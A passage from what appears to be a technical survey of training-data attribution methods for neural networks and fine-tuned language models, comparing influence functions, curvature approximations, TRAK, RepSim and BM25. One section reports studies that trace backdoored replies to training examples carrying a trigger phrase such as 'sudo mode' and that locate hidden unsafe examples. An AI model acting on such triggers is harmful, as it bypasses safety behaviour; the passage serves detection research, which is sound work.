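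Short horizons suit data selection because the scores only have to guide the next few updates. But an accurate two-step score may be little help in predicting how deleting an example from the training data would change the finished model if the example appeared hundreds of steps before the end of training.

### Checkpoints and repeated epochs

The final checkpoint alone is usually a poor basis for TracIn. On MNIST, Pruthi and colleagues found that scores from one checkpoint in the middle of training agreed better with the full TracIn sum than scores from the last checkpoint. By the end, most losses had levelled off and their gradients were small. Checkpoints from periods when the loss was falling quickly were more informative than evenly spaced ones. The test did not compare the scores with the effects of retraining.

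The examples identified can also depend on the checkpoint. When Pruthi and colleagues searched CIFAR-10 for wrong labels, they found more mislabelled deer and frogs with the checkpoint from epoch 30, and more mislabelled trucks with the one from epoch 150.

For predicting the effect of removal, the unrolled formula suggests taking the training example's gradient from a checkpoint near the step that used it and the query's gradient from the final model. If η*hT* is small in the relevant directions, the dot product of these gradients is a reasonable estimate under plain gradient descent. Otherwise, the score must also account for the curvature of the steps in between. If the model was trained with Adam, computing the score also requires the optimizer's running averages, so anyone planning to attribute a fine-tuned model's behavior to its training data should save them with each checkpoint.

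Fine-tuning over several epochs uses each example more than once. Hara and colleagues add up the effects of all its uses, whereas the tests by Deng and colleagues remove an example from one step and leave its other uses in place. If the two copies in the two-step run above are treated as one example seen in two epochs, removing either use raises the query's loss by 0.094, but removing both raises it by 0.469. When one use is removed, the model learns more from the other, so a one-step removal can greatly understate the effect of deleting the example from the dataset.

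The epochs also contribute unequally. If η*h* times the number of steps per epoch is 1, and the example's gradient stays constant, the last of three epochs supplies about 67% of the total effect in that direction, the second 24% and the first 9%. In much flatter directions, all three contribute about equally. But the gradient usually shrinks as the model learns the example, which increases the earlier epochs' share. Saving a checkpoint in every epoch captures this decline, whereas the final checkpoint gives only the last gradient, which may be close to zero for an example the model has memorised.

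## Approximating the curvature

A cheap stand-in for the Hessian can put training examples in the wrong order, and so can the damping that makes it invertible. Take again the model with two parameters whose training loss has curvature 100 along the first and 1 along the second. The query's gradient is (1, 1), and the training examples A and B have gradients (10, 0) and (0, 1). Ignoring the shared minus sign, the gradient dot product scores A at 10 and B at 1. The inverse Hessian, with different amounts of damping, gives these scores:

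| Damping λ | Score of A | Score of B |
|---|---|---|
| 0 | 0.100 | 1.000 |
| 1 | 0.099 | 0.500 |
| 10 | 0.091 | 0.091 |
| 100 | 0.050 | 0.010 |

B ranks above A without damping, the two tie at λ = 10, and A ranks above B again at λ = 100, because the damping then outweighs the difference between their curvatures. Under the rule λ = 1/(ηT) from the previous section, a damping of 10 corresponds to ηT = 0.1, so A matters more in runs with a smaller ηT and B in runs with a larger one.

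### The Gauss-Newton matrix and iterative solvers

The Gauss-Newton matrix G, which appeared above in the derivation of the PBRF, is the closest of the usual substitutes. The Hessian is the sum of G and a second term:

$$H=G+\frac1n\sum_{i=1}^{n}\sum_k\frac{\partial L_i}{\partial y_{ik}}\,\nabla^2_\theta\,y_{ik}$$

Here y_ik is the model's *k*th output on example *i*. G contains the curvature of the loss as a function of the outputs. The approximation discards the second term, which contains the curvature of the outputs as functions of the parameters. That term is close to zero in the kernel regime. It is also small when the model predicts its training data almost perfectly, since ∂L/∂y is then close to zero.

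Replacing the Hessian with G removes negative curvature but saves no memory, because the two matrices are the same size. With cross-entropy loss, G also equals the Fisher information matrix, which can be estimated by sampling labels from the model's predictions and averaging the outer products of the resulting gradients. Using the real labels instead gives a different matrix, the empirical Fisher. For example, if there are two possible tokens and the model assigns the correct one a probability of 0.99, the example adds 0.0099φφᵀ to the Fisher matrix but only 0.0001φφᵀ to the empirical Fisher. Examples the model has learned therefore contribute very little to the empirical Fisher.

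LiSSA, the solver that Koh and Liang used, works with G without ever writing it out. To multiply the query's gradient *g* by the damped inverse, it starts from v₀ = 0 and repeats

$$v_{k+1}=v_k-\alpha(G+\lambda I)v_k+\alpha g$$

estimating G on a random batch each time. It then averages several such sequences to reduce the noise. With enough iterations the answer is exact, but α must stay below one over the largest curvature, so flat directions converge slowly. In the two-parameter example with α = 0.005 and no damping, the first iteration ranks A and B as the dot product does. B overtakes A only after 21 iterations and needs about 460 to come within 10% of its true score. The curvatures of real networks differ by much larger factors.

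According to *Better Training Data Attribution via Better Inverse Hessian-Vector Products*, stopping after *J* iterations has roughly the same effect on the score as adding 1/(α*J*) to the damping. Someone who intends λ = 0.01 but runs 200 iterations at α = 0.01 gets an effective damping of about 0.5.

### K-FAC and EK-FAC

The block-diagonal form of G treats each layer separately, which greatly reduces the compute needed for the inverse but discards the overlap between layers. If twelve layers all moved the output in the same way, this form would underestimate the curvature along their shared direction by a factor of twelve.

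Even one block is usually too large. A 768 by 768 weight matrix in GPT-2 has a block with 3.5 × 10¹¹ entries, or 1.4 terabytes at four bytes each. K-FAC (Kronecker-factored approximate curvature) reduces this to two 768 by 768 matrices, which take up less than five megabytes. It relies on the form of the gradient in a linear layer, which is the outer product of the layer's input *a* and the error signal δ that arrives by backpropagation. The exact block is an average of products, and K-FAC replaces it with a product of averages:

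$$\mathbb{E}[aa^\top\otimes\delta\delta^\top]\approx\mathbb{E}[aa^\top]\otimes\mathbb{E}[\delta\delta^\top]$$

The symbol ⊗ is the Kronecker product, which multiplies each entry of the left matrix by the whole of the right one.

K-FAC ignores any correlation between inputs and errors. Consider a layer with a single weight, where the squared input *a*² and the squared error δ² are each 4 on half of the tokens and 0 on the rest. If they are large on the same tokens, the true curvature is half of 16, or 8. If they are never large together, it is 0. K-FAC multiplies their averages, so it gives 2 × 2 = 4 in both cases.

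EK-FAC corrects K-FAC's eigenvalues. It keeps K-FAC's directions but measures the curvature along each one as the mean square of the gradient in that direction. This gives the correct value, 8 or 0, in the single-weight case. In a larger layer, the directions can also be wrong, and changing the eigenvalues does not correct them.

### TRAK, DataInf and the identity matrix

TRAK multiplies each gradient by a random matrix to compress it to a few hundred or a few thousand numbers, then computes and inverts a curvature matrix in the compressed space. It uses gradients of the model's output, as in the kernel regime, and averages the scores over several trained models. Random projection roughly preserves dot products, but it mixes steep and flat directions. Compressing the two-parameter example to one number, by adding the two coordinates and dividing by √2, leaves a single curvature of 50.5. Dividing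 both scores by 50.5 cannot change their order, so A's score is still the higher one, by ten to one. A larger projection size is not always better in practice. In the paper on inverse-Hessian products, a search over sizes from 128 to 20,480 selected 512 for a ResNet-9 on CIFAR-10.

DataInf, which Kwon and colleagues designed for models fine-tuned with LoRA, builds the curvature from the gradients gᵢ of individual examples and then swaps the order of averaging and inversion:

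$$\Big(\frac1n\sum_i g_ig_i^\top+\lambda I\Big)^{-1}\approx\frac1n\sum_i\big(g_ig_i^\top+\lambda I\big)^{-1}$$

Each inverse on the right has a simple closed form, so no large matrix needs inverting. But the swap can undo much of the correction. Suppose the curvatures of 100 and 1 come from two equal groups of examples, one with gradient (√200, 0) and the other with (0, √2). With λ = 1, A scores 0.10 and B scores 0.50 on the left side, but they score 5.02 and 0.67 on the right, which restores the dot product's order. This happens because each example has curvature only along its own gradient, so its inverse is 1/λ in every perpendicular direction. When gradients point in many different directions, the average of the inverses is close to a multiple of the identity matrix.

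Using the identity matrix itself discards all the curvature and gives the gradient dot product.

### Which step loses most

In *Better Hessians Matter*, Hong, Mlodozeniec and colleagues (2025) tested the effect of each successive approximation. They trained small fully connected networks on 1,617 images of handwritten digits, 8 by 8 pixels each, so that they could compute every matrix exactly. For each setting, they retrained on 100 random halves of the data, with 50 seeds per half. More faithful matrices generally gave a higher LDS. The full Hessian scored about the same as the Gauss-Newton matrix or slightly higher, followed by the block-diagonal form, EK-FAC and K-FAC.

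The table shows each step's share of the total decline from the Hessian to K-FAC, for an eight-layer network. "Error" is the step's share of the increase in matrix error, which measures how far the approximate inverse is from inverting the Hessian. "LDS" is the step's share of the fall in LDS.

| Step | Error, 10 epochs | LDS, 10 epochs | Error, 100 epochs | LDS, 100 epochs | Error, 1,000 epochs | LDS, 1,000 epochs |
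|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Hessian to Gauss-Newton | 4% | 72% | 3% | 19% | 0% | 5% |
| Gauss-Newton to block-diagonal | 7% | 13% | 13% | 26% | 8% | 47% |
| Block-diagonal to EK-FAC | 30% | −2% | 27% | 30% | 51% | 9% |
| EK-FAC to K-FAC | 60% | 18% | 58% | 24% | 41% | 39% |

Hong and colleagues conclude that K-FAC's wrong eigenvalues cause most of the error and most of the loss in attribution quality. The table supports this for the matrix error at 10 and 100 epochs, but not for the LDS. After 10 epochs, moving to the Gauss-Newton matrix added almost no matrix error but caused most of the fall in LDS, so a small matrix error can evidently lie in directions that strongly affect influence. After 1,000 epochs, the largest part of the fall came from ignoring the overlap between layers, as EK-FAC also does.

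Longer training reduced the matrix error and brought the methods closer together, so even a large share of the gap at 1,000 epochs is a smaller difference than the same share after shorter training. Greater depth instead lowered the LDS of every method and widened the differences between them, partly because deeper networks had more overlap between layers. Width made little difference.

A fine-tuned model close to its linearisation would lose much less from the Gauss-Newton step than the networks in the 10-epoch column, even though fine-tuning runs are also short. Those networks started from random weights, where the outputs are strongly nonlinear in the parameters. Hong and colleagues also used no damping and dropped only curvatures smaller than 0.0001. The 1/(ηT) rule gives damping of about 0.13 for their 10-epoch run, more than a thousand times that cutoff. Some of the differences between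 the matrices may therefore come from flat directions that should have counted for little in such a short run.

### More accurate inverses

ASTRA, the method in the paper on inverse-Hessian products, combines EK-FAC with LiSSA's iterations. It starts from the ordinary EK-FAC answer and runs a few hundred iterations per query to account for the curvature information EK-FAC discards. It multiplies each update by the damped EK-FAC inverse, which evens out the curvature so that flat directions converge almost as fast as steep ones.

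With the same damping for both methods, ASTRA had a higher LDS than EK-FAC in almost every setting. The tests covered small networks, a ResNet-9 and GPT-2 fine-tuned on WikiText-2, for which the measured effects came from 1,000 fine-tuned models. ASTRA scores from a single model reached an LDS of about 0.5 in many settings, and averaging scores over several models often raised this to 0.6. The largest gain was on the ResNet-9, where averaged scores had an LDS of 0.25 with EK-FAC and 0.6 with ASTRA. Language models are unlikely to show a gain that large, because EK-FAC makes further simplifying assumptions for convolutional layers, which they rarely contain.

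Another experiment tested how much low-curvature directions contribute to the influence scores. It first restricted the calculation to directions with curvature above 0.1, then lowered the threshold in stages to 0.00001. On MNIST and FashionMNIST, the LDS rose substantially as the calculation included flatter directions. Approximations that keep only the highest-curvature directions, or that reach the flat ones last, can therefore lose much of the signal. However, the experiment used light damping of 0.0001, and heavier damping would have reduced the weight of the flat directions.

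### Sampling instead of inverting

A Bayesian influence function does not use the Hessian. In *Bayesian Influence Functions for Hessian-Free Data Attribution*, Kreer, Wu and colleagues (2025) compute it by taking many noisy gradient steps from the trained model, while a spring-like penalty of strength γ pulls the parameters back towards their trained values. They record every example's loss along the way. The score is minus the covariance between the losses of the training example and the query across these steps.

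This works because the sampled models vary most in flat directions. In the two-parameter example, their variance would be 1/100 along the first parameter and 1 along the second. The loss on A changes by ten times the displacement along the first parameter, so its covariance with the query's loss is 10 × 1/100 = 0.1. For B, the covariance is 1. These values equal the inverse-Hessian scores. To leading order, the method computes the damped influence function, with γ as the damping, and it also captures some higher-order curvature that the usual formula omits.

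For a ResNet-9 on CIFAR-10, the Bayesian scores matched EK-FAC's within the margin of error, and both beat TRAK and the gradient dot product. Results were worse in a language-model test, in which Kreer and colleagues fine-tuned Pythia-14M on 4,096 sequences of Wikipedia text and retrained it on 100 random halves of that data.

| Method | LDS | Standard deviation |
|---|---|---|
| EK-FAC | 0.221 | 0.125 |
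| Gradient dot product | 0.198 | 0.109 |
| Bayesian influence function | 0.110 | 0.112 |

These figures are not comparable with other LDS values in the literature, because Kreer and colleagues' formula correlates predicted and actual losses across queries within each retrained model, whereas the usual LDS correlates them across retrained models for each query.

The Bayesian result is the best from a wide search over settings, and Kreer and colleagues attribute its poor performance to the difficulty of sampling. Their settings support this explanation. They used γ = 50,000 and gave the average training loss a weight of 800, which amounts to damping of about 62 on the average loss. With damping that heavy, a well-sampled score should be close to the plain dot product unless the curvature is very large, but their score did much worse than the dot product. With 1,200 draws, each estimated correlation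 would have a standard error of about 0.03 even if the draws were independent. Successive draws resemble each other, so the actual error is probably larger.

For some tasks, sampling is faster and needs less storage than EK-FAC. EK-FAC's fitted matrices for a Pythia model with 2.8 billion parameters took up 41 gigabytes, and sampling needs nothing comparable. When Kreer and colleagues scored 400 training sequences against 18 queries, sampling was about a hundred times faster than EK-FAC on the largest models. Sampling also gives the influence of every training token on every query token in one pass. Its speed advantage shrinks when there are many queries, because EK-FAC only has to be fitted once.

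### One bit per coordinate

Storing the training gradients avoids recomputing them for every query, but one gradient for a model with 32 billion parameters takes up about 62 gigabytes. *Scaling Influence Functions in LLMs Through Eigenbasis-Corrected One-Bit Gradient Projection* (Heo, Rosser and Kim, September 2026) compresses such a gradient to about 116 kilobytes.

Heo and colleagues first multiply every query and training gradient by (G + λI)^(−1/2), using EK-FAC for G, which turns the influence score into an ordinary dot product. In the two-parameter example without damping, the query becomes (0.1, 1), A becomes (1, 0) and B becomes (0, 1), so the query's dot products with A and B are again 0.1 and 1. They then keep the EK-FAC directions with the largest curvature and use principal component analysis to find the combinations of those directions along which the training gradients vary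 most. Finally, they store only the sign of each coordinate and one average magnitude per layer. For example, a layer's coordinates (3, −2, 1) become (2, −2, 2).

Such coarse rounding works because the rescaling has already made the coordinates more similar in size. On GPT-2, scores from one-bit and 16-bit storage had a median correlation of 0.89 to 0.92. The correlation was 0.09 to 0.60 for LoGRA, the earlier compression method, when it used random projections.

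Heo and colleagues tested the method against retraining on GPT-2 fine-tuned on WikiText-2. At 96 kilobytes per example, it had a higher LDS than every rival compression method had at 1,536 kilobytes. At 384 kilobytes, its LDS came close to that of uncompressed K-FAC, whose gradients take up 162 megabytes each. They also removed the 50 to 300 training blocks with the highest scores and retrained with five seeds. Removing the blocks their method selected raised perplexity more than removing those selected by the other compression methods.

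Retraining OLMo 2 models with 1 to 32 billion parameters would have taken too much compute, so the paper instead measures how closely the compressed scores reproduce EK-FAC's ranking of 1,000 training examples. It justifies this with the GPT-2 results, where agreement with EK-FAC was correlated with LDS across 28 configurations. The rank correlation was 0.95 for agreement on the top 20 examples and 0.84 for agreement on the whole ranking.

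That is good evidence for comparing compressed versions of an influence function, which nearly all of the 28 configurations were, but weaker evidence that EK-FAC is accurate on a 32-billion-parameter model. A score that corrected EK-FAC's errors, as ASTRA does, would be rated lower on this test for disagreeing with EK-FAC.

### When plain gradients do as well

In the Pythia-14M test, adding curvature raised the dot product's LDS by only 0.023, which is small compared with the standard deviations. But in the GPT-2 test by Heo and colleagues, EK-FAC outperformed the other methods that scale to large models, including the dot product at the final checkpoint. Both tests used small language models fine-tuned on Wikipedia text with AdamW at a peak learning rate of 3 × 10⁻⁵.

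Run length is the most likely explanation. The Pythia run had one epoch with batches of 256, which is 16 steps, and the models retrained on half the data had eight. The GPT-2 run had three epochs with batches of 8, or about 1,750 steps. As the previous section explained, the dot product is close to the correct score when the run is this short and the learning rate is low. The models also differed in size by a factor of about nine, and these two tests cannot separate the effect of size from that of run length. Retraining tests on larger models do not resolve this either, since EK-FAC performed at chance in Ilyas and Engstrom's test on Gemma-2B.

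Differences in damping could explain other disagreements. On CIFAR-10, Kreer and colleagues used a damping of 10⁻⁸ for EK-FAC, the same value as Bae and colleagues in 2024. Heo and colleagues used a tenth of the average curvature in each layer, and a few steep directions can dominate that average. If one direction has curvature 1,000 and 999 others have 0.01, a tenth of the average is about 0.1, ten times the curvature of almost every direction. The damped inverse then acts on those 999 directions almost like a multiple of the identity matrix. Two papers can therefore both report "EK-FAC" results when one uses nearly an undamped inverse and the other uses something close to a dot product with the steepest directions removed.

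Some dot-product methods also divide each gradient by its length, which partly corrects for curvature, as the inverse Hessian does. Gradients that point in high-curvature directions tend to be long, because the Fisher matrix is an average of squared gradients. In the two-parameter example, the raw dot product favors A by ten to one, but dividing by length makes A and B tie. The measured benefit of including curvature is therefore smaller when EK-FAC is compared with normalised gradients than with raw ones.

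Normalisation works better for retrieval than for predicting the effects of retraining. A retrieval test measures only whether the right examples rank first, so a method can score well even if it loses the size of each effect. The LDS sums the scores of thousands of examples, so a few scores of the wrong size can make the sum inaccurate. As with other proxy tests, a method can also do well at retrieval by detecting a shared topic or label, so a dot product that matches EK-FAC on retrieval may still be worse at predicting the effects of retraining.

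Whether a method corrects for curvature before or after projection also matters. Heo and colleagues took two rival compression methods that correct after projection and instead applied the more detailed EK-FAC correction before it. Agreement with uncompressed EK-FAC generally got worse. Only a curvature estimate made after projection can account for how the projection mixed the directions.

### Choosing the damping without retraining

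If retraining would take too much compute, a starting value for λ is 1/(ηT), where η is the effective learning rate and T is the number of training steps. With momentum of 0.9, each gradient eventually moves the parameters ten times as far as the listed learning rate implies. The MNIST runs in the ASTRA experiments had a listed rate of 0.03 and 1,920 steps, so the formula gives 1/(0.3 × 1,920), or about 0.0017. ASTRA used 0.0052, which is what the formula gives for one of three equal segments of the run.

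Adam makes a much larger difference. ASTRA's damping for GPT-2 was 0.011, but putting the listed learning rate of 3 × 10⁻⁵ and a segment of 582 steps into the formula gives 57. The likely reason is Adam's division of each step by √v, which enlarges the steps enormously when gradients are small. If one treats this rescaling as fixed during the run, the damping for parameter *i* becomes

$$\lambda_i=\frac{\sqrt{v_i}}{\eta T}$$

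A typical √v of 0.0002 would reduce 57 to 0.011. The formula also implies that no single λ is right for every parameter, so a separate value for each layer is better than one for the whole model. Someone who has saved Adam's running averages can compute these values directly. With a learning-rate schedule, the sum of the learning rates over all steps replaces ηT.

The damping value also has to match the scale of the loss. Damping of 0.01 on the average loss per example is equivalent to 100 on the summed loss of 10,000 examples, and software differs in whether it averages or sums over the tokens in a text. With an iterative solver, 1/(α*J*) should be well below the intended λ, or the effective damping will depend on the solver's settings rather than on λ.

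It is then worth computing the scores at a tenth of this value, at ten times it, and with the plain dot product. With EK-FAC this takes little extra compute, because changing λ requires no new fitting and each training gradient can be used for all the versions. If the same examples stay at the top, the choice of damping matters little for that query. If they change, as A and B do, the ranking depends on an assumption about the run that cannot be tested from the scores.

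Agreement with the PBRF is a poor way to choose λ, because it can improve while agreement with retraining gets worse. Agreement with EK-FAC is no better, since it depends on EK-FAC's own damping. When there is enough compute, it is better to retrain a smaller model from the same family on random subsets of the same data and find the multiple of the formula's value that works best. The large model should then use the same multiple, not the same λ, because λ depends on the size of the gradients and the length of the run.

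## What gradient, hidden-state and text similarity pick up

Most of the scores discussed so far are computed from gradients. Two others use no gradients and take less compute. They rank training examples by their similarity to the query, either in the model's hidden states or in wording. In some tests on fine-tuned language models, hidden-state similarity identified the right training examples almost every time, while influence functions did worse than chance. In another test, hidden-state similarity identified almost none of the right examples.

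### Hidden states and shared words

RepSim, short for representation similarity, runs the model on the query and on each training example and takes the final layer's hidden state at the last token of each text. Each training example's score is the cosine similarity between its hidden state and the query's, which is 1 if the two vectors point in the same direction and 0 if they are perpendicular.

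BM25 is a search-engine formula that uses only the words in the two texts. A document gets credit for each query word it contains, and more credit for rarer words. At common settings, the score of a document *d* is

$$\sum_{w\in q}\log\frac{N-n_w+0.5}{n_w+0.5}\cdot\frac{2.5\,c_w}{c_w+1.5\,(0.25+0.75\,\ell_d/\bar\ell)}$$

where *N* is the number of documents, n_w is the number that contain the word *w*, c_w is how often *w* occurs in *d*, and ℓ_d/ℓ̄ is the length of *d* divided by the average length. Among 500 documents, a word that appears in 10 of them has a weight of 3.8, while a word that appears in 200 has a weight of 0.4. In a document of average length, a second occurrence raises the credit by only 43%.

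Neither BM25 nor RepSim estimates how the model would differ if it hadn't trained on an example. BM25 doesn't use the model, so its score would be the same either way. RepSim uses the model's hidden states but not the loss, so it doesn't show whether an example helps or harms. Suppose a query and two training examples contain the same question, and the model gives "yes" a probability of 0.7. The answer is "yes" in the query and the first example, but "no" in the second. The hidden states just before the answer are identical, so comparing them gives both examples a score of 1. The error signal at the output is −0.3 when the answer is "yes" and 0.7 when it is "no". Ignoring the usual minus sign, the query's gradient dot products with the two examples are therefore proportional to 0.09 and −0.21, which correctly have opposite signs. Comparing hidden states after the answer would distinguish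 the examples, but still wouldn't show that one is harmful.

Both scores may nevertheless correlate with the effects of retraining, because similar examples often do affect each other.

### Harmful examples, classes and backdoors

*Do Influence Functions Work on Large Language Models?* (Li, Zhao and colleagues, 2024) compares RepSim with the gradient dot product and with LiSSA and DataInf, which add an approximate curvature correction. The models were chat versions of Llama-2-7B and Mistral-7B, fine-tuned with rank-4 LoRA.

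Each query had a set of training examples, chosen in advance, that a good score should rank highly. For a harmful reply, these were 20 harmful instructions with compliant answers, which were mixed with different numbers of harmless examples. For a query from a labelled dataset, they were the examples of the same class, such as the same emotion, sentence transformation or type of arithmetic problem. For a backdoored reply, they were the examples with the same trigger, a phrase such as "sudo mode" that makes the model comply with harmful requests. The table shows how often, in percent, the top-ranked example was one of these for Llama-2.

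| Test | Gradient dot product | LiSSA | DataInf | RepSim |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Harmful examples, 50% of the data | 95.0 | 95.0 | 92.5 | 97.5 |
| Harmful examples, 25% | 29.2 | 40.8 | 52.5 | 97.5 |
| Harmful examples, 8% | 0.1 | 0.3 | 7.3 | 97.7 |
| Emotion, 5 classes | 26.7 | 27.2 | 33.2 | 88.5 |
| Sentence transformations, 10 classes | 14.0 | 15.0 | 39.0 | 100 |
| Arithmetic problems, 10 classes | 98.0 | 98.0 | 99.0 | 100 |
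| Backdoor, 1 trigger | 72.0 | 72.0 | 73.0 | 100 |
| Backdoor, 5 triggers | 42.6 | 42.6 | 26.0 | 100 |

When harmful examples made up 8% of the data, the dot product did far worse than the 8% accuracy expected from choosing at random. On Mistral, the dot product fell less sharply, to 21%, and RepSim was at 96%.

RepSim was much worse at finding the whole group. When harmful examples made up 8% of the dataset, its top 20 contained about half of them on Llama-2 and only 16%, or about three, on Mistral. Someone using it to clean the dataset would have left many harmful examples in place.

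### Three explanations for the failure

Li and colleagues attribute the failure partly to errors in the inverse Hessian. They argue that with LoRA the Hessian has low rank, meaning that most directions are flat, so the damped inverse is close to 1/λ times the identity matrix. This approximation is wrong for strongly curved directions, which matter most because training gradients tend to lie along them. With λ = 0.1, the damped inverse for a direction of curvature 100 is about 0.01, whereas 1/λ is 10. The approximation does fit their experiments, where they ran LiSSA for only ten iterations and its accuracy on Mistral was within 0.1 percentage points of the dot product's in all nine tests. The results are therefore good evidence against the dot product but weak evidence against influence functions with an accurate inverse.

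Another explanation is that fine-tuning does not settle at a clear minimum. As training continued, RepSim's accuracy stayed high while the gradient methods' accuracy fluctuated, and DataInf's rose and fell with the dot product's. Training on the harmful mixtures lasted up to 50 epochs, long enough for the gradients of memorised examples to shrink almost to zero. An example that the model still fitted poorly would have a large gradient, and so a large dot product with many different queries, which could explain the results below chance. For a query about insider trading, the dot product and LiSSA both ranked an explanation of linear regression first. Cosine similarity would have removed the effect of gradient size, but Li and colleagues did not test it on gradients.

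They think the most fundamental explanation is that changes in parameters do not reflect changes in behavior. Harmless and harmful fine-tuning both moved Llama-2's parameters by a distance of 0.13, but harmless fine-tuning changed its rate of compliance with harmful requests by 0.24 percentage points and harmful fine-tuning changed it by 90.71. However, influence scores depend on how far the parameters move along the query's gradient, not on the total distance. These distances are therefore not evidence that loss and behavior diverge, though the two certainly can, and may have done so in the rewriting experiments of Luo and colleagues.

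### Sharing a class is not the same as influence

These proxy tests are based on the assumption that the most influential examples share a class or trigger with the query. But an example from another class can also be influential, because the model can learn the boundary between the two classes from it.

The assumption holds for the harmful examples as a group. Llama-2 complied with 0.48% of held-out harmful requests after fine-tuning on harmless data alone, compared with 90.48% after fine-tuning on a mixture. A score that ranks harmless examples first therefore fails to identify the cause. But if 19 harmful examples are enough to produce the behavior, removing any one of the 20 changes very little, so even a perfect leave-one-out score might not rank the harmful examples first.

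For the labelled classes, Li and colleagues tested whether the selected examples were useful by fine-tuning new models on only the training examples that each method ranked highest. On emotions and sentence transformations, RepSim's selections produced more accurate models than the gradient methods' selections. On arithmetic, all the selections worked about as well as the full dataset. RepSim is evidently good at choosing examples that teach these tasks, but removing those examples from the full dataset might do little harm, since similar ones would remain.

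RepSim scores may also depend more on the subject of a request than on the behavior the example teaches. Jiao and colleagues hid fewer than 100 unsafe examples among 10,000 ordinary conversations. In a harder version, the safe data also included refusals of similar unsafe requests. The table shows results for Llama-3.1-8B as the area under the precision-recall curve, which is 1 for a perfect ranking and below 0.01 for a random one.

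| Method | Ordinary safe data | With refusals |
|---|---|---|
| RepSim | 0.989 | 0.585 |
| LESS (gradient cosines over checkpoints) | 0.627 | 0.372 |
| Gradient cosine | 0.567 | 0.442 |
| Gradient dot product | 0.371 | 0.234 |
| WildGuard (safety classifier) | 0.827 | 0.817 |

RepSim was near-perfect only when the data had no safe examples that looked like unsafe ones. Adding such examples barely affected WildGuard, a language model trained to recognise unsafe content, so someone who only wants to find unsafe text may not need attribution. Gradient cosine beat the dot product in both versions of the test, which is consistent with the suspicion that a few gradients with large norms worsened the dot product's results in the earlier tests.

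### Tracing invented facts

*Elucidating the Design Space of LM Data Attribution* (2026) presents the Controlled Attribution Benchmark, which uses facts that a model could not have known before fine-tuning. Yu, Wang and colleagues fine-tuned Qwen3.5-4B with LoRA on documents about 50 invented facts, with 1 to 50 documents per fact. In one task, each fact was a function that always returns the same value, with new tokens for both the function and the value. In the other, each fact was a sorting rule, such as sending suitcases with a red strap to the Birch queue and all other suitcases to the Cedar queue.

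The documents about functions included tutorials, test suites and cheat sheets, while the queries used a sentence that appeared in none of them. For a fact with *N* documents, recall is the share of those documents that rank in the top *N*. A random ranking would have a recall of 0.02 at every *N*. The table shows the results for functions.

| Method | N = 1 | N = 5 | N = 10 | N = 30 | N = 50 |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
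| TRAK, 4,000 numbers per gradient | 0.88 | 0.53 | 0.24 | 0.08 | 0.07 |
| TRAK, 126,976 numbers per gradient | 0.97 | 0.96 | 0.84 | 0.52 | 0.51 |
| EK-FAC | 0.70 | 0.74 | 0.67 | 0.37 | 0.45 |
| Gradient dot product | 0.01 | 0.03 | 0.12 | 0.09 | 0.11 |
| RepSim | 0.09 | 0.11 | 0.11 | 0.12 | 0.07 |
| BM25 | 1.00 | 1.00 | 1.00 | 1.00 | 1.00 |

RepSim, which was nearly perfect in most of the tests by Li and colleagues, was weak throughout and averaged only 0.14 on the sorting rules. This is probably because it depends on the last token. In the earlier tests, a query and its matching examples had the same layout, so their last tokens played similar roles. Here the query stops just before the answer, while a document may end with the closing line of a tutorial. BM25 had perfect recall because the function's name appears only in the documents about it.

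Recall fell for TRAK and EK-FAC when more documents repeated each fact, and Yu and colleagues conclude that repetition makes attribution harder. But two other factors contributed. Much of TRAK's collapse came from compressing gradients too far, since a version that compressed them less still had a recall of 0.51 with 50 documents per fact. Yu and colleagues also kept every run at about 1,000 steps, so the model saw each document 200 times when there was one per fact and 4 times when there were 50. Doubling the number of facts from 50 to 100, with 10 documents each, also cut EK-FAC's recall from 0.67 to 0.22.

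These results also bear on Li and colleagues' explanations. EK-FAC's average recall was 0.59, compared with 0.07 for the dot product, so an effective curvature correction can make a large difference in a fine-tuned model. Adding up dot products over eight checkpoints, as TracIn does, raised the average only to 0.21, so relying on the last checkpoint seems to explain only part of the dot product's failure.

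Yu and colleagues also made a harder version of the test by adding one distractor for every document about a function. Each distractor was a single line in the query's exact format that gave the same answer for a different function. Recall fell to about zero for TRAK and RepSim, and averaged 0.06 for EK-FAC. BM25 still averaged 0.96 because the distractors did not contain the right function's name.

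### Confident tokens and long documents

Yu and colleagues traced part of the failure to the loss. If the model gives the correct token a probability *p*, the cross-entropy loss is −log *p*, and its gradient is −∇*p*/*p*. An alternative is the negative log-odds, −log[*p*/(1 − *p*)], whose gradient is −∇*p*/[*p*(1 − *p*)]. Therefore

$$\nabla L_{\text{cross-entropy}}=(1-p)\,\nabla L_{\text{log-odds}}$$

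The two gradients point in the same direction, but cross-entropy shrinks the gradient of any token the model predicts confidently. It scales the gradient by 0.4 for a token with a probability of 0.6 and by 0.001 for one with a probability of 0.999. After fine-tuning, the token that states the invented fact can be among those the model predicts most confidently in the document, so it may contribute almost nothing to the score.

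TRAK weights each whole document by a similar factor, one minus the average probability of its tokens. The factor was about 0.008 for the memorised documents and 0.18 for the distractors. The distractors therefore had more than 20 times the weight, and one of them ranked first for every query.

Averaging over a document's tokens weakens the evidence further. A document about a function had roughly 240 tokens, most of them irrelevant to the query, while a distractor had roughly 12. Yu and colleagues tried replacing cross-entropy with log-odds for the training documents, and also averaging only each document's ten highest-scoring tokens. The table shows average recall.

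| Task and method | Cross-entropy, all tokens | Cross-entropy, top 10 | Log-odds, all tokens | Log-odds, top 10 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Functions, dot product | 0.07 | 0.12 | 0.99 | 1.00 |
| Functions, EK-FAC | 0.59 | 0.89 | 1.00 | 1.00 |
| With distractors, dot product | 0.00 | 0.14 | 0.05 | 0.99 |
| With distractors, EK-FAC | 0.06 | 0.87 | 0.18 | 1.00 |
| Sorting rules, dot product | 0.04 | 0.05 | 0.22 | 0.31 |
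| Sorting rules, EK-FAC | 0.19 | 0.35 | 0.48 | 0.55 |

Across six methods, the two changes together raised average recall by 35 to 72 percentage points. Changing the loss was enough without distractors, but with them, much of the remaining problem came from dividing by document length, which favors very short texts. Summing the log-odds scores instead of averaging them raised recall to 0.85 for the dot product and 0.99 for EK-FAC, even with every token included.

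The model was trained on cross-entropy, so any estimate of the effect of one more step on the document should include the factor 1 − *p*. Changing the loss removes this factor, so the score no longer estimates the effect of reweighting the document at the final checkpoint. But an estimate at that checkpoint understates how much the model learned from the document earlier, when *p* was low, and dropping the factor partly compensates for this.

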